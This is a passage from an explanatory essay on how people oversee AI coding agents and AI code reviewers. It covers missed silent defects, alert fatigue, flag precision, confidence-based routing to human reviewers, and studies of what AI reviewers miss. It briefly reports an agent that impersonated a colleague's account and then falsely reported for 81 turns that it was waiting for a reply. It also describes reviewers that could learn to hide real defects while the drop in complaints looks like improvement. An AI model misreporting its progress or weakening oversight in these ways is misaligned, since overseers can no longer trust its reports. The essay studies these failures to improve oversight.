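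A team that measured only whether a person took part would see no difference between the two kinds of change. The records can also understate scrutiny, since a maintainer can read a change closely and merge it without writing anything. Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, which could explain part of the difference in comments.

### Checks that could not reveal the defect

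Comments and clicks show that a person was active, but that activity may have been unable to reveal the defect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 36 people, who each completed six short Python tasks using a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants saw no verdict from an AI reviewer, but passing checks played a similar part. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

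Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 65 cases they did some checking beyond the passing checks, but they often checked the wrong things. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up each member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its own code, would not necessarily expose the mistake. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

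In 40 of the 71 cases, participants tested something specific to the task's requirements. They produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, recognised it in 30, and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by other routes. In five cases, the evidence was on the screen but the participant did not see what it meant, much as the circuit-board inspectors searched the boards without noticing every fault.

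Low confidence rarely signalled a missed defect, since participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they had missed it. Time spent was a better indicator. Participants took 10.8 minutes on average when they recognised the defect and 5.8 when they did not, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. More proficient Python programmers fixed more silent defects, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

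Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after learning how their solutions to the first three tasks had done. They did extra checking about as often in both rounds but recognised defects more often in the second. Practice may explain some of the gain, and some participants said they had begun to suspect traps. Unlike these participants, who learned their results, Anthropic's testers could approve the dangerous command without seeing any harm follow.

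A visible failure may also sharpen attention, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the contrast as suggestive because those 11 cases involve only six people and the defects varied greatly in difficulty. If it holds up, a single good result can undo most of the caution that a failure creates. In a queue where 95% of changes are sound, nearly every change follows a sound one, so a reviewer would rarely have much of that caution.

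## Wrong flags and alert fatigue

A flag should make people careful again after a run of good results has made them complacent. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, a flagged change is about six times as likely to be defective as an average one, so it deserves a close reading. But people may not read it closely if earlier flags were often wrong, and the share of correct flags can fall even if the AI reviewer never changes.

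### Better agents, noisier flags

In the example, precision fell from 30% to 7% when the share of defective changes dropped from 5% to 1% and the reviewer stayed the same. If the agents improve further and only 0.5% of their changes are defective, then in every 1,000 changes the reviewer flags 4 of the 5 defective ones and about 100 of the 995 sound ones, so fewer than 4% of its flags are right.

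The people who handle the flags gain little from the agents' improvement. They have 104 flags to check instead of 135, but find only a tenth as many defects. To bring precision back to 30%, the AI reviewer would have to flag sound changes about one-tenth as often while still catching 80% of defects. The defect rate may not fall this far in practice, since teams can give better agents harder work.

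### What a flag is worth

Low precision does not by itself make flags useless. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the AI code reviewer that OpenAI built for Codex, its coding agent. They want the reviewer to raise findings that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose, for illustration, that a correct flag saves 900 minutes, which is the 1,000 minutes of later trouble assumed earlier minus 100 minutes to fix the defect now. Checking any flag takes 30 minutes, and a wrong flag loses another 5 to interruption. If p is the chance that a flag is right, its expected value in minutes is 900p − 30 − 5(1 − p), or 905p − 35, which is zero when p is about 3.9%.

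| Defective changes | Correct flags per 1,000 changes | Wrong flags per 1,000 changes | Precision | Average value of checking a flag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 233 minutes |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% | 33 minutes |
| 0.5% | 4 | 99.5 | 3.9% | about zero |

A developer who checks every flag therefore does well at 30% precision, still gains a little at 7%, and breaks even at the defect rate of 0.5%. The break-even point depends heavily on what the flags concern. If a correct flag saves only 60 minutes, 54% of the flags must be right to justify the checking. Trębacz and colleagues add that a correct comment about style can have negative value, such as one that points out a typo in a personal research notebook.

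The expression assumes that somebody checks every flag. If people check only half of them, the reviewer provides half the value, and people may check a smaller share as precision falls. In that case, a wrong flag loses more than the 5 minutes in the example. Ignoring a correct flag loses 870 minutes. If each wrong flag makes people 10 percentage points more likely to ignore one later correct flag, it loses an average of 92 minutes instead of 5, and the break-even precision rises from 3.9% to about 12%.

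### The cry-wolf effect

After many false alarms, people respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In some laboratory experiments, people responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern called probability matching. A developer who did this at 30% precision would check 40 of the 135 flags. If she picked them at random, she would reach only 12 of the 40 flagged defects, although checking every flag would have been worthwhile. Ignoring most flags makes more sense if she can tell at a glance which ones are wrong.

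People who can inspect the evidence themselves may respond differently. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for values outside a safe range. One group had no aid. Another had a perfect aid that spoke an alert when the gauge left the range. The other two groups had aids that were right on 60% of trials, and the researchers told each of these groups which kind of error to expect.

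One of these imperfect aids caught all 40 gauge failures but gave 32 false alarms, so 56% of its alerts were right. The other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Students with the false-alarm aid were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no aid. Their sensitivity was 2.04 on the standard scale, compared with 3.03 without an aid and 2.61 with the aid that missed failures.

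The false alarms reduced compliance mainly by slowing people down. Students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, compared with 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid. They still confirmed 93% of true alerts, far more than probability matching would predict, and wrongly accepted 35% of false alerts. Apparently they were checking the gauge before they answered.

False alarms also reduced reliance. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students using it could have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded. But they kept the target centred less well during silent trials than students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they were still watching the gauge. Misses did not similarly reduce compliance. Students whose aid missed failures responded to its alerts as fast as students with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms damage trust more widely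 because people notice them at once, while a miss may go unnoticed. The same is true in code review, where a developer can often see within minutes that a flag is wrong but may never hear about a defect that the reviewer missed.

The groups had only about eight students each, and everyone learned after each 30-second trial whether they had been right. The loss of reliance may matter less in code review. In the experiment, watching the gauge during silence was wasted effort, but some approved changes contain defects. A developer who distrusts a noisy reviewer and reads approved changes anyway will sometimes find one.

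Many flags may also tire people, regardless of how many are correct. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer of an AI coding agent's actions who becomes more likely to approve without looking after each decision. In the model, safety is greatest when the system refers only some actions to the reviewer, and referring more can reduce safety. The model uses real scored actions but a simulated reviewer, so it shows how fatigue could reverse the benefit of extra flags but doesn't establish at what point that happens.

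### Alarms in hospitals, security and software

Hospitals have the longest record of mass-produced alerts. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact badly, hospital software shows a warning that the doctor can override. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts, all in the "very severe" category.

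Most of the overrides seem to have been reasonable, but prescribers may still have passed over many alerts that mattered. Pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of those cases. If the reviewed overrides were typical, about 1,080 of the alerts overridden over the three years would have warranted a recommendation.

A doctor who overrides an alert may still act on it. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that physicians in a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. The two most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). Taken at face value, these overrides were partial compliance, though some physicians may have chosen a convenient answer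 from a menu.

Alert fatigue is a decline in responsiveness over time, so a single override rate cannot establish it. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* describes a study of two large medical centres in which the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. The rise may have occurred because doctors became less responsive or because the alerts became less relevant. According to the review, fatigue from one type of alert can also reduce responses to other types, much as the students' distrust of alerts extended to the absence of alerts.

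Security teams face much lower base rates. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large organisation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts related to real attacks. At 30 minutes per alert, analysts would spend about 5,000 hours for every alert that related to an attack. Checking every alert could conceivably be worth the money, since the paper also cites an IBM estimate of $4.88 million for the average data breach, but few teams have the staff to do it.

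Analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alerts, skimming by severity, and relying too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign. Attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots. Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) described making worse decisions under a steady stream of false alarms. These accounts do not measure how many attacks the analysts missed.

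Static-analysis tools, which scan code for likely bugs without running it, are the closest precedent for AI code review. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, studied 433 alarms from the Chinese technology company Tencent, of which 328 were false. Developers there spend 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm. At 15 minutes per alarm, they would spend about an hour checking alarms for each real bug they found, which is worthwhile if the bug is serious. Tencent requires someone to inspect every alarm and a second person to confirm each one judged false, so its developers cannot abandon the tool.

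Developers may ignore a noisy AI reviewer or limit its use if they have the choice. In the survey and interviews by Newman and colleagues, one developer expected colleagues to ignore their company's review bot because its first versions had been "super noisy". Another let an AI reviewer post comments automatically until colleagues complained, and now runs it privately and sifts through the results. But of the surveyed developers who responded to AI comments, 89% said they had checked whether the comments were valid or relevant, and only 4% said they mostly ignored them. These are self-reports, but they suggest that most developers still look at the flags.

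### How companies tune their AI reviewers

OpenAI accepted a modest loss of recall for higher precision, so that developers would trust its reviewer's comments. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers will bypass a slow or noisy system. The team can adjust the balance by instructing the reviewer to report anything from only the most certain and critical problems to as many problems as possible.

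The resulting reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of those on human-written pull requests. The gap may exist because agents make fewer mistakes, which would lower precision as in the example, or because authors care less about code they did not write. The reviewer may also be worse at checking Codex's code, since in a separate test it found a smaller share of the known bugs there than in human-written code. These figures date from 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced the models they describe.

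The share of comments that lead to code changes is an imperfect measure of precision, because developers can dismiss correct comments. In a talk, Trębacz (2025) recalled dismissing comments on her own code and finding only after an hour's investigation that the reviewer was right. A busy developer might not have investigated, and the correct comments would then have counted as failures.

GitHub and Anthropic both published figures in 2026 on how often their AI reviewers comment, but the two companies measured different things. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot comments in 71% of its reviews, averaging about 5.1 comments per review. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports findings on 84% of the company's own pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, and on 31% of those with fewer than 50. Anthropic's engineers marked fewer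 than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but engineers can ignore a bad comment without marking it, so the true error rate could be higher.

Two studies of public projects rank the same products differently. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) counted the comment threads that somebody had marked as resolved on GitHub. *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* (Zhao) used a language model to judge whether the code's author had addressed each comment before the merge. Zhao works for Cursor, which makes the product that ranked first in Zhao's study.

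| AI reviewer | Threads marked resolved (Cynthia and colleagues) | Comments addressed before merge (Zhao) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Copilot | 72.9% | 46.7% |
| Cursor | 67.2% | 78.1% |
| Codex | 54.8% | 45.1% |

Developers can close a thread without fixing the problem, or leave it open after fixing it. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions in unresolved threads and found that developers had accepted the AI's comment in 114 of them. They had rejected it in 112 because the code was that way on purpose, and in 67 because the comment was wrong. Such discussions are rare, since about 93% of unresolved comments received no reply. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, adds that a fix can be partial and that later changes can undo it.

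A high resolution rate can also reflect easy requests, because accepting a wording change in two clicks counts as much as repairing a security flaw. In Cynthia and colleagues' data, the strongest predictor of resolution was a ready-made code change attached to the comment. About 20% of Copilot's resolved comments concerned documentation, while 88% of those from Cursor and Codex concerned functional defects.

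Stricter measures give less favourable figures. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents and 56.5% of those made by people. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) searched comments for words associated with important problems and found that 12 of 13 AI reviewers used them in fewer than 60% of their comments. The sample contained only 98 pull requests, all abandoned, and a keyword search misses useful comments phrased in other ways. None of these figures gives a reviewer's true precision, but most suggest it is far above the 3.9% in the example.

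### Quiet reviewers miss more

If every correct comment saved 900 minutes, companies would be far too cautious, because even a flag with a 10% chance of being right would be worth showing. Their caution makes sense if most comments save much less, or if extra wrong comments would make developers less attentive. To see the drawback of caution, suppose the AI reviewer in the example has a stricter setting that catches 50% of defects and flags only 2% of sound changes.

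| Illustrative setting | Flags | Correct flags | Precision | Defects among approvals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Noisy | 135 | 40 | 30% | 10 of 865 (1.2%) |
| Quiet | 44 | 25 | 57% | 25 of 956 (2.6%) |

If people check every flag, the noisy setting saves 525 hours by OpenAI's formula, and the quiet one saves 351. The quiet setting saves more only if noise leads people to check fewer than about two-thirds of the noisy setting's flags while they still check all of the quiet setting's. A team choosing between the settings therefore needs to know how its own people respond to noise, which it can't learn by testing the reviewer alone.

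The quiet setting also more than doubles the defect rate among approved changes. By the earlier rule, the expected benefit of reading an approved change rises from about 8 minutes to 18, close to the 20 minutes it takes. Developers would have more reason to read approved changes, but the reviewer's accurate flags might make them less inclined to do so. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety, and Trębacz said in her talk that some people were already starting to do this. They also report that fewer merged pull requests needed a later bug fix, which suggests that the reviewer was still reducing escaped defects overall.

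In Newman and colleagues' survey, 54% of developers said that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time, while 42% reported nitpicking that often and 35% reported inaccurate comments that often. The question about misses sets a demanding standard, since a reviewer that catches nine out of ten important issues still fails it. Even so, the answers give little support to the idea that noise is the only problem worth fixing.

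### Reducing noise without losing defects

A company can avoid part of this trade-off by checking flags before it shows them. Early versions of Bugbot, Cursor's AI reviewer, examined each change eight times, discarded problems found in only one pass, and had another model check the rest. Kaplan reports in *Building a better Bugbot* that between July 2025 and January 2026, the share of flagged bugs that authors fixed rose from 52% to over 70%, while flags per review rose from 0.4 to 0.7. Fixed bugs more than doubled, from about 0.2 to 0.5 per review, while unfixed ones stayed near 0.2. Cursor credits the largest gains to a later design in which the reviewer decides where to investigate.

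At Tencent, Du and colleagues found that combining a language model with static analysis removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms while keeping recall high. If such a filter kept every real bug in their sample, precision would rise from 24% to at least 84%. But if it discarded the alarm for a real bug, nobody would see that alarm and the bug would be missed.

Severity labels help people choose among flags without hiding any. GitHub (2026) now marks Copilot's comments as high, medium or low severity. This approach has limits. In the hospital data, prescribers overrode 88.2% of alerts even in the "very severe" category. People will ignore a top category if most of its alerts are irrelevant. Labels can also mean that nobody reads the lowest category, as happens when security analysts skim by severity.

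Severity describes how much harm a defect would do, and a graded alarm also shows how likely the flag is to be right. In the example, the reviewer could show the quiet setting's 44 flags first and the other 91 from the noisy setting in a second list. About 16% of the flags in the second list would be right, and checking one would still save 114 minutes on average. People could still find all 40 detected defects, but only if they opened the second list.

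Grouping helps when many flags have the same cause. Copilot now reports a repeated problem once instead of at every occurrence, which loses no information if the group is accurate. At the teaching hospital, one combination of two types of blood thinner produced 49.8% of the very severe alerts, so improving the rule for that combination could have removed a large share of the interruptions. The hospital's alerts also did not account for relevant facts about individual patients, and OpenAI found a comparable weakness in reviewers that see only the changed lines. Giving the reviewer access to the whole codebase and letting it run code produced more critical findings and fewer false alarms.

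Suppressing comments about style is the simplest remedy, and it hides few serious defects if the categories are accurate. Cursor's early filter removed compiler warnings and documentation errors for this reason. Letting the reviewer learn from developers' reactions which comments to suppress is riskier. Bugbot now writes its own rules from downvotes, replies and the problems that human reviewers raise, and Zhao reports more than 44,000 such rules. A downvote may mean that the comment was wrong, or that it was right but a tired developer did not take the time to verify it. If the reviewer learns from the second kind, it will stop reporting real defects, and the drop in complaints will look like an improvement.

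## Routing only uncertain cases to people

In confidence routing, the AI reviewer gives each approval or flag a confidence score to indicate how close the decision was. The team accepts high-scoring verdicts of either kind and has people decide the rest. For example, a change approved with a score of 55% goes to a person, while one flagged with a score of 99% goes straight back to the agent. This works only if low scores fall mainly on wrong verdicts and people judge those cases better than the AI does.

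### From a score to a threshold

The simplest score is stated confidence, a percentage the model is prompted to give along with its verdict. Another is agreement across repeated samples. If a team runs the AI reviewer ten times on the same change and eight verdicts match, the score is 80%, but this costs ten times as much as a single run. A third comes from a trained probe, a small statistical model that uses the AI model's internal activity to predict whether the verdict is right. A probe takes little computation to run, but it requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models usually lack.

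The team then has people fully check a few hundred items and compares the results with the scores. If the score is calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts scored 80% will be right. If only 65% of them are right, the team can relabel that score as 65%. Relabelling corrects the percentages but leaves the cases in the same order, so the score is no better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

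*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that routing by threshold depends on whether right verdicts get higher confidence scores than wrong ones. An AI reviewer that is right 75% of the time and states 75% confidence in every case is perfectly calibrated but useless for routing. One that states 99% for every right verdict and 98% for every wrong one is badly calibrated, yet a threshold between the two would send every wrong verdict to a person. AUROC, a common measure of this ordering, is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Calibration matters once a team treats the score as a probability, for example to weigh the consequences of errors.

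Choosing the threshold means trading coverage against error. Coverage is the share of verdicts that the team accepts without a person checking them, and error is the share of those accepted verdicts that are wrong. Suppose an AI reviewer judges 1,000 changes and gets 130 of them wrong. Accepting every verdict would give 100% coverage and 13% error.

| Accept verdicts scored | Coverage | Wrong among accepted | Cases left for people |
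|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% or more | 50% | 2.0% | 500 |
| 80% or more | 75% | 4.7% | 250 |
| 60% or more | 90% | 8.9% | 100 |
| Any score | 100% | 13.0% | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 95% to 80% halves the work left for people. The 250 additional verdicts contain 25 errors, a rate of 10%, but the average error rate across all 750 verdicts is only 4.7% because the first 500 are much more accurate. A team that looks only at the average may accept cases it would have wanted a person to see.

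The last step is to test the chosen threshold on labelled cases that were not used to choose it. The threshold that performs best on one set of cases usually does so partly by luck, and will do worse on new ones.

### The person's advantage

A low score shows that the AI is likely to be wrong, but sending the case to a person helps only if the person is more likely to be right. Without a review, the expected loss is the chance that the AI is wrong times the cost of an error. With a review, it is the chance that the person is wrong times the same cost, plus the cost of the review. A review is therefore worthwhile when

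(P(AI wrong) − P(person wrong)) × cost of an error > cost of review.

Suppose that people had also judged all 1,000 changes, so that the team could compare error rates.

| AI reviewer's score | Cases | AI wrong | People wrong | Errors removed per 100 reviews |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% or more | 500 | 2% | 4% | −2 |
| 80% to 94% | 250 | 10% | 8% | 2 |
| 60% to 79% | 150 | 30% | 15% | 15 |
| Below 60% | 100 | 50% | 45% | 5 |

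If an error wastes 1,000 minutes and a review takes 20, people must be two percentage points more accurate than the AI reviewer for a review to break even. Reviewing the highest-scoring group would add errors, even ignoring the time it takes. The AI reviewer does worst on the lowest-scoring group, but people do almost as badly there, perhaps because the requirements are ambiguous. If people have time for only 150 reviews, starting from the lowest score would remove 12.5 errors on average, while using all 150 on the group scored 60% to 79% would remove 22.5.

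Unlike the earlier rule for reading an approved change, this one accounts for the errors people introduce when they overrule a correct verdict, as well as the errors they remove. The advantage needed to justify a review still depends on the stakes, so one threshold will rarely suit every change. For a login page mistake that wastes 10,000 minutes, an advantage of 0.2 points is enough.

A team has to measure people's error rate on the cases they would receive, under normal working conditions. People who see only uncertain cases will see errors more often, which should counteract the tendency to miss rare errors. But in Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, people who received a more suspicious set of actions were not measurably more careful. People's accuracy may also depend on what the AI reviewer shows them.

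### Learning when to defer

Learning to defer builds the comparison between AI and person into training. Older methods let a model decline to answer in return for a fixed penalty, regardless of who would answer instead. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced that penalty with the errors of the person who would take over. For each training case, the quantity to minimise is

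(1 − d) × model's error + d × (person's error + cost of review),

where d is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it answers. A model trained this way learns to keep a doubtful case when people do even worse on cases like it. It can also afford to be weak on cases that people handle well.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treated deferring as one more answer a model can give. An AI reviewer built this way would choose among approving, flagging and deferring. With enough data and a flexible enough model, their training method leads to the best division of work, in which the model defers whenever the person is more likely to be right than the model's own best answer. In the illustrative table, such a reviewer would learn to decide the top group itself, and if people's time were limited, it would send them the group scored 60% to 79% first.

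Both methods need records of what people decided on cases with known answers, including easy cases that nobody would normally send them. Few software teams have such records. The records also reflect how specific people performed at the time, so a model trained on a careful reviewer's decisions will defer too often to a tired reviewer.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

A team without records of people's decisions can still control the error rate among the verdicts it accepts. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to do this for AI judges that predict which of two answers people would prefer. The user sets a target, such as 80% agreement with people among accepted verdicts, and a tolerable risk of missing it.

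The procedure scores each verdict by having the model imitate several human annotators and measuring how much they agree. To decide which scores are high enough, it starts from the strictest threshold and uses labelled cases to calculate a cautious upper limit on the error rate among the verdicts it accepts. It then lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the limit exceeds 20%. When a cheap model's score is too low, the case moves to a stronger model. If no model scores high enough, the system gives no verdict, and a team could send the case to a person.

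The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones, and that the labels are right. It also covers only the average over accepted verdicts. If login changes make up 1% of those verdicts, most verdicts on login changes could be wrong without breaking a 5% error limit. Strict limits also need many labelled cases. If every accepted verdict in the test is right, 59 are enough for 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. A 1% limit takes 299, or more if any are wrong.

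### Sixteen systems on clinical audits

Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, applied the whole procedure to 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits. In each audit, an agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answered yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and stated its confidence. The score came from the agent itself, without a separate AI reviewer. The overall accuracy of agent and people together is

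coverage × accuracy of accepted cases + (1 − coverage) × accuracy of people.

For each system, the researchers used half of the cases to find the threshold that needed the least human review while aiming for overall accuracy five percentage points above the 76% target. They then tested that threshold on the other half. A system qualified only if the researchers could be 95% confident that its overall accuracy was at least 76%.

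| System | Accuracy alone | AUROC | Cases sent to people | Accuracy with people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 22.4% | 83.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.676 | 33.9% | 80.9% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 90.0% |

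GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 are almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needs about a third more human review because its confidence is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. If cases had been sent to people at random, either system would have needed review of about 48% of them to reach the same margin above the target. Routing by stated confidence reduced the share reviewed by about 19 percentage points for Sonnet 5 and 9 for GPT-5.4. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was essentially unrelated to AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so a team cannot infer one from the other.

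The review percentages are less precise than they look. Qwen was as accurate as MiniMax and better at ranking its answers by confidence, yet it needed nearly twice as much review. This was because its stated confidence took a limited set of values, and the nearest usable threshold sent far more cases to people than the target required. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems across a range of targets. GLM-5.2 scored 76.2% with only 10.9% review, but it failed to qualify because 375 test cases were too few to rule out a true accuracy below 76%. Of the thresholds the researchers tried across the range of targets, 95% qualified with the five-point margin and only 46% without it.

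No one reviewed the cases that the systems sent to people. To calculate the combined accuracy of systems and people, Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would get 90% of these cases right. This assumption caps the combined accuracy at 90%, and every system already had to send people more than 90% of cases to reach 85%. People might do worse than assumed, since what confuses an agent may also confuse a clinician. Sonnet 5's threshold would still meet a 76% accuracy target if people got only 68% of the cases sent to them right, but GPT-5.4's would meet it only if they got 81% right.

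Even a qualifying system can miss many errors. By the formula, about 16% of the Sonnet 5 answers accepted without review were wrong. That error rate may be tolerable in a retrospective audit, but few teams would accept it when merging code.

### Errors that raise no doubt

Those accepted errors had high scores, so no person would have seen them. Google's Gemini models stated 100% confidence on up to 73% of the cases, and no threshold can separate cases with the same score. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 74.5% of the half of cases it was most confident about, barely better than its 70.9% overall. A team using it would have to accept nearly all its confident errors or review every case.

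Confident errors can persist even when evidence against them is available. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and analyzes 95 other failed runs. In 72% of those 95 runs, something contradicted the error before the run failed, and no agent acted on it in 88% of those cases.

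An AI model did the annotating in that study. The study covers only failures, so it cannot show how often agents notice their mistakes in time. It does suggest that an agent's own confidence is a poor guide to errors it has already built on. Wang and colleagues conclude that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught most of the errors.

### What AI code reviewers miss

Adding a second reviewer is easier than making the reviewers independent. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 historical bugs from public projects and 800 from two private codebases at a large company. Each reviewer received the pull request that had introduced the bug, without being told that a bug existed, and ranked its findings by severity. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, ranked the bug among its top five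 findings in 71.9% of the public cases.

In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both described it as working as intended. A score based on agreement would have been high even though the condition was faulty. Combining reviews from three different models did not help more than combining three reviews from one model. For bugs that people had found only after merging, detection rose from 49.0% to 52.8% with different models and to 53.6% with one model.

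An agent and an AI reviewer built on the same model may share even more mistakes, because the reviewer may accept the same wrong assumptions that the agent made. Yang and colleagues did not test this pairing. The closest evidence so far is that OpenAI's reviewer performed worse on code from OpenAI's own agent, though this could have other causes.

People and the AI also tend to miss the same bugs. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before merging, but only 64.2% of those they had missed. Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the AI together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. That figure combines the bugs people had caught, which were half of the benchmark by design, with the 64.2% of the other half that Opus 5 caught. The calculation assumes that people would read as carefully after an AI review as without one, which the experiments on complacency give reason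 to doubt.

The AI reviewers missed more bugs under some recognisable conditions:

- **Large or mixed changes.** Detection fell as changes grew, and also when one pull request combined several kinds of change, such as source code, tests and configuration.
- **Bug fixes.** The odds of catching a new bug were about half as high when the pull request was itself meant to fix a bug. Reviewers may concentrate on whether the fix works.
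- **Bugs outside the changed lines.** The odds were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required other files, project knowledge or running the code.
- **Private codebases.** Detection fell by up to 25.5%, partly because only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in public projects.

Across the models, 95.6% of reviews opened the file that contained the bug, but only 56.2% identified the bug. Most failures therefore came from not understanding the code rather than not finding the right file. Running the code made up only about 8% of the reviewers' steps.

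A team can see the size and type of a change before any review, so it can use them for routing alongside the confidence score. It still needs to consider whether a person would review the change better than the AI. Human reviewers also do worse on large changes, according to earlier research that Yang and colleagues cite, so splitting a large change may help more than sending it to a person. People were better than the AI reviewers at catching maintainability problems, which make code harder to understand and change later, but worse at catching severe bugs. Yang and colleagues would let AI work without human review only on narrow pull requests where a mistake would do little harm.

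### Thresholds that go out of date

A threshold can fail even if nobody changes it. If the agents in the example of 1,000 changes take on harder work, and 10% of their changes are defective instead of 5%, the defect rate among approved changes will rise from 1.2% to 2.4%. The AI reviewer's scores may look the same, so only a check of approved changes would reveal the increase.

Replacing the AI model can also invalidate a threshold. Yang and colleagues found that some upgrades raised overall detection, but in up to 8.9% of cases the new model missed a bug that the old one had caught. With an upgrade to Opus 5, this happened in at most 1.2% of cases. A new model may also use the confidence scale differently, so its 90% may not mean the same as the old model's 90%. Chatrath and colleagues treat a material change to the agent, its tools or the kind of work as a reason to rerun the test.

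### Tasks where AI judges are near chance

When an AI can hardly judge a task, its judgments offer little basis for choosing which cases to send to people. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The other models' results were statistically indistinguishable from chance, including those of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

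Stated confidence was unstable too. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, so the same pair could fall above or below a routing threshold depending on which proposal came first. A team could run both orders and treat a large difference as a sign of doubt, but a model that answers consistently may still be wrong.

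A 17-point advantage for people would justify reviewing every pair if a wrong choice wasted more than about six times as much time as a review takes. That condition is easy to meet, since choosing a poor research project can waste months. But the 77% applies to pairs chosen because a researcher was very confident and saw a clear difference in quality. When researchers compared proposals written for the same question, before any discussion, other researchers agreed with their preferences only 53% of the time. Sending ordinary pairs to a single researcher might therefore achieve little.

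More time might help both the researchers and the models. A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 used little text to reason and could not search the web. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, though the other models tested did not improve consistently. Discussion seemed to help the researchers when they were sure of their judgment. Agreement with other researchers was 59% for strongly confident preferences before discussion and 68% for those after it. For decisions this difficult, having two people discuss a case may work better than sending it to one person's queue.

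## What the reviewer shows and how people use it

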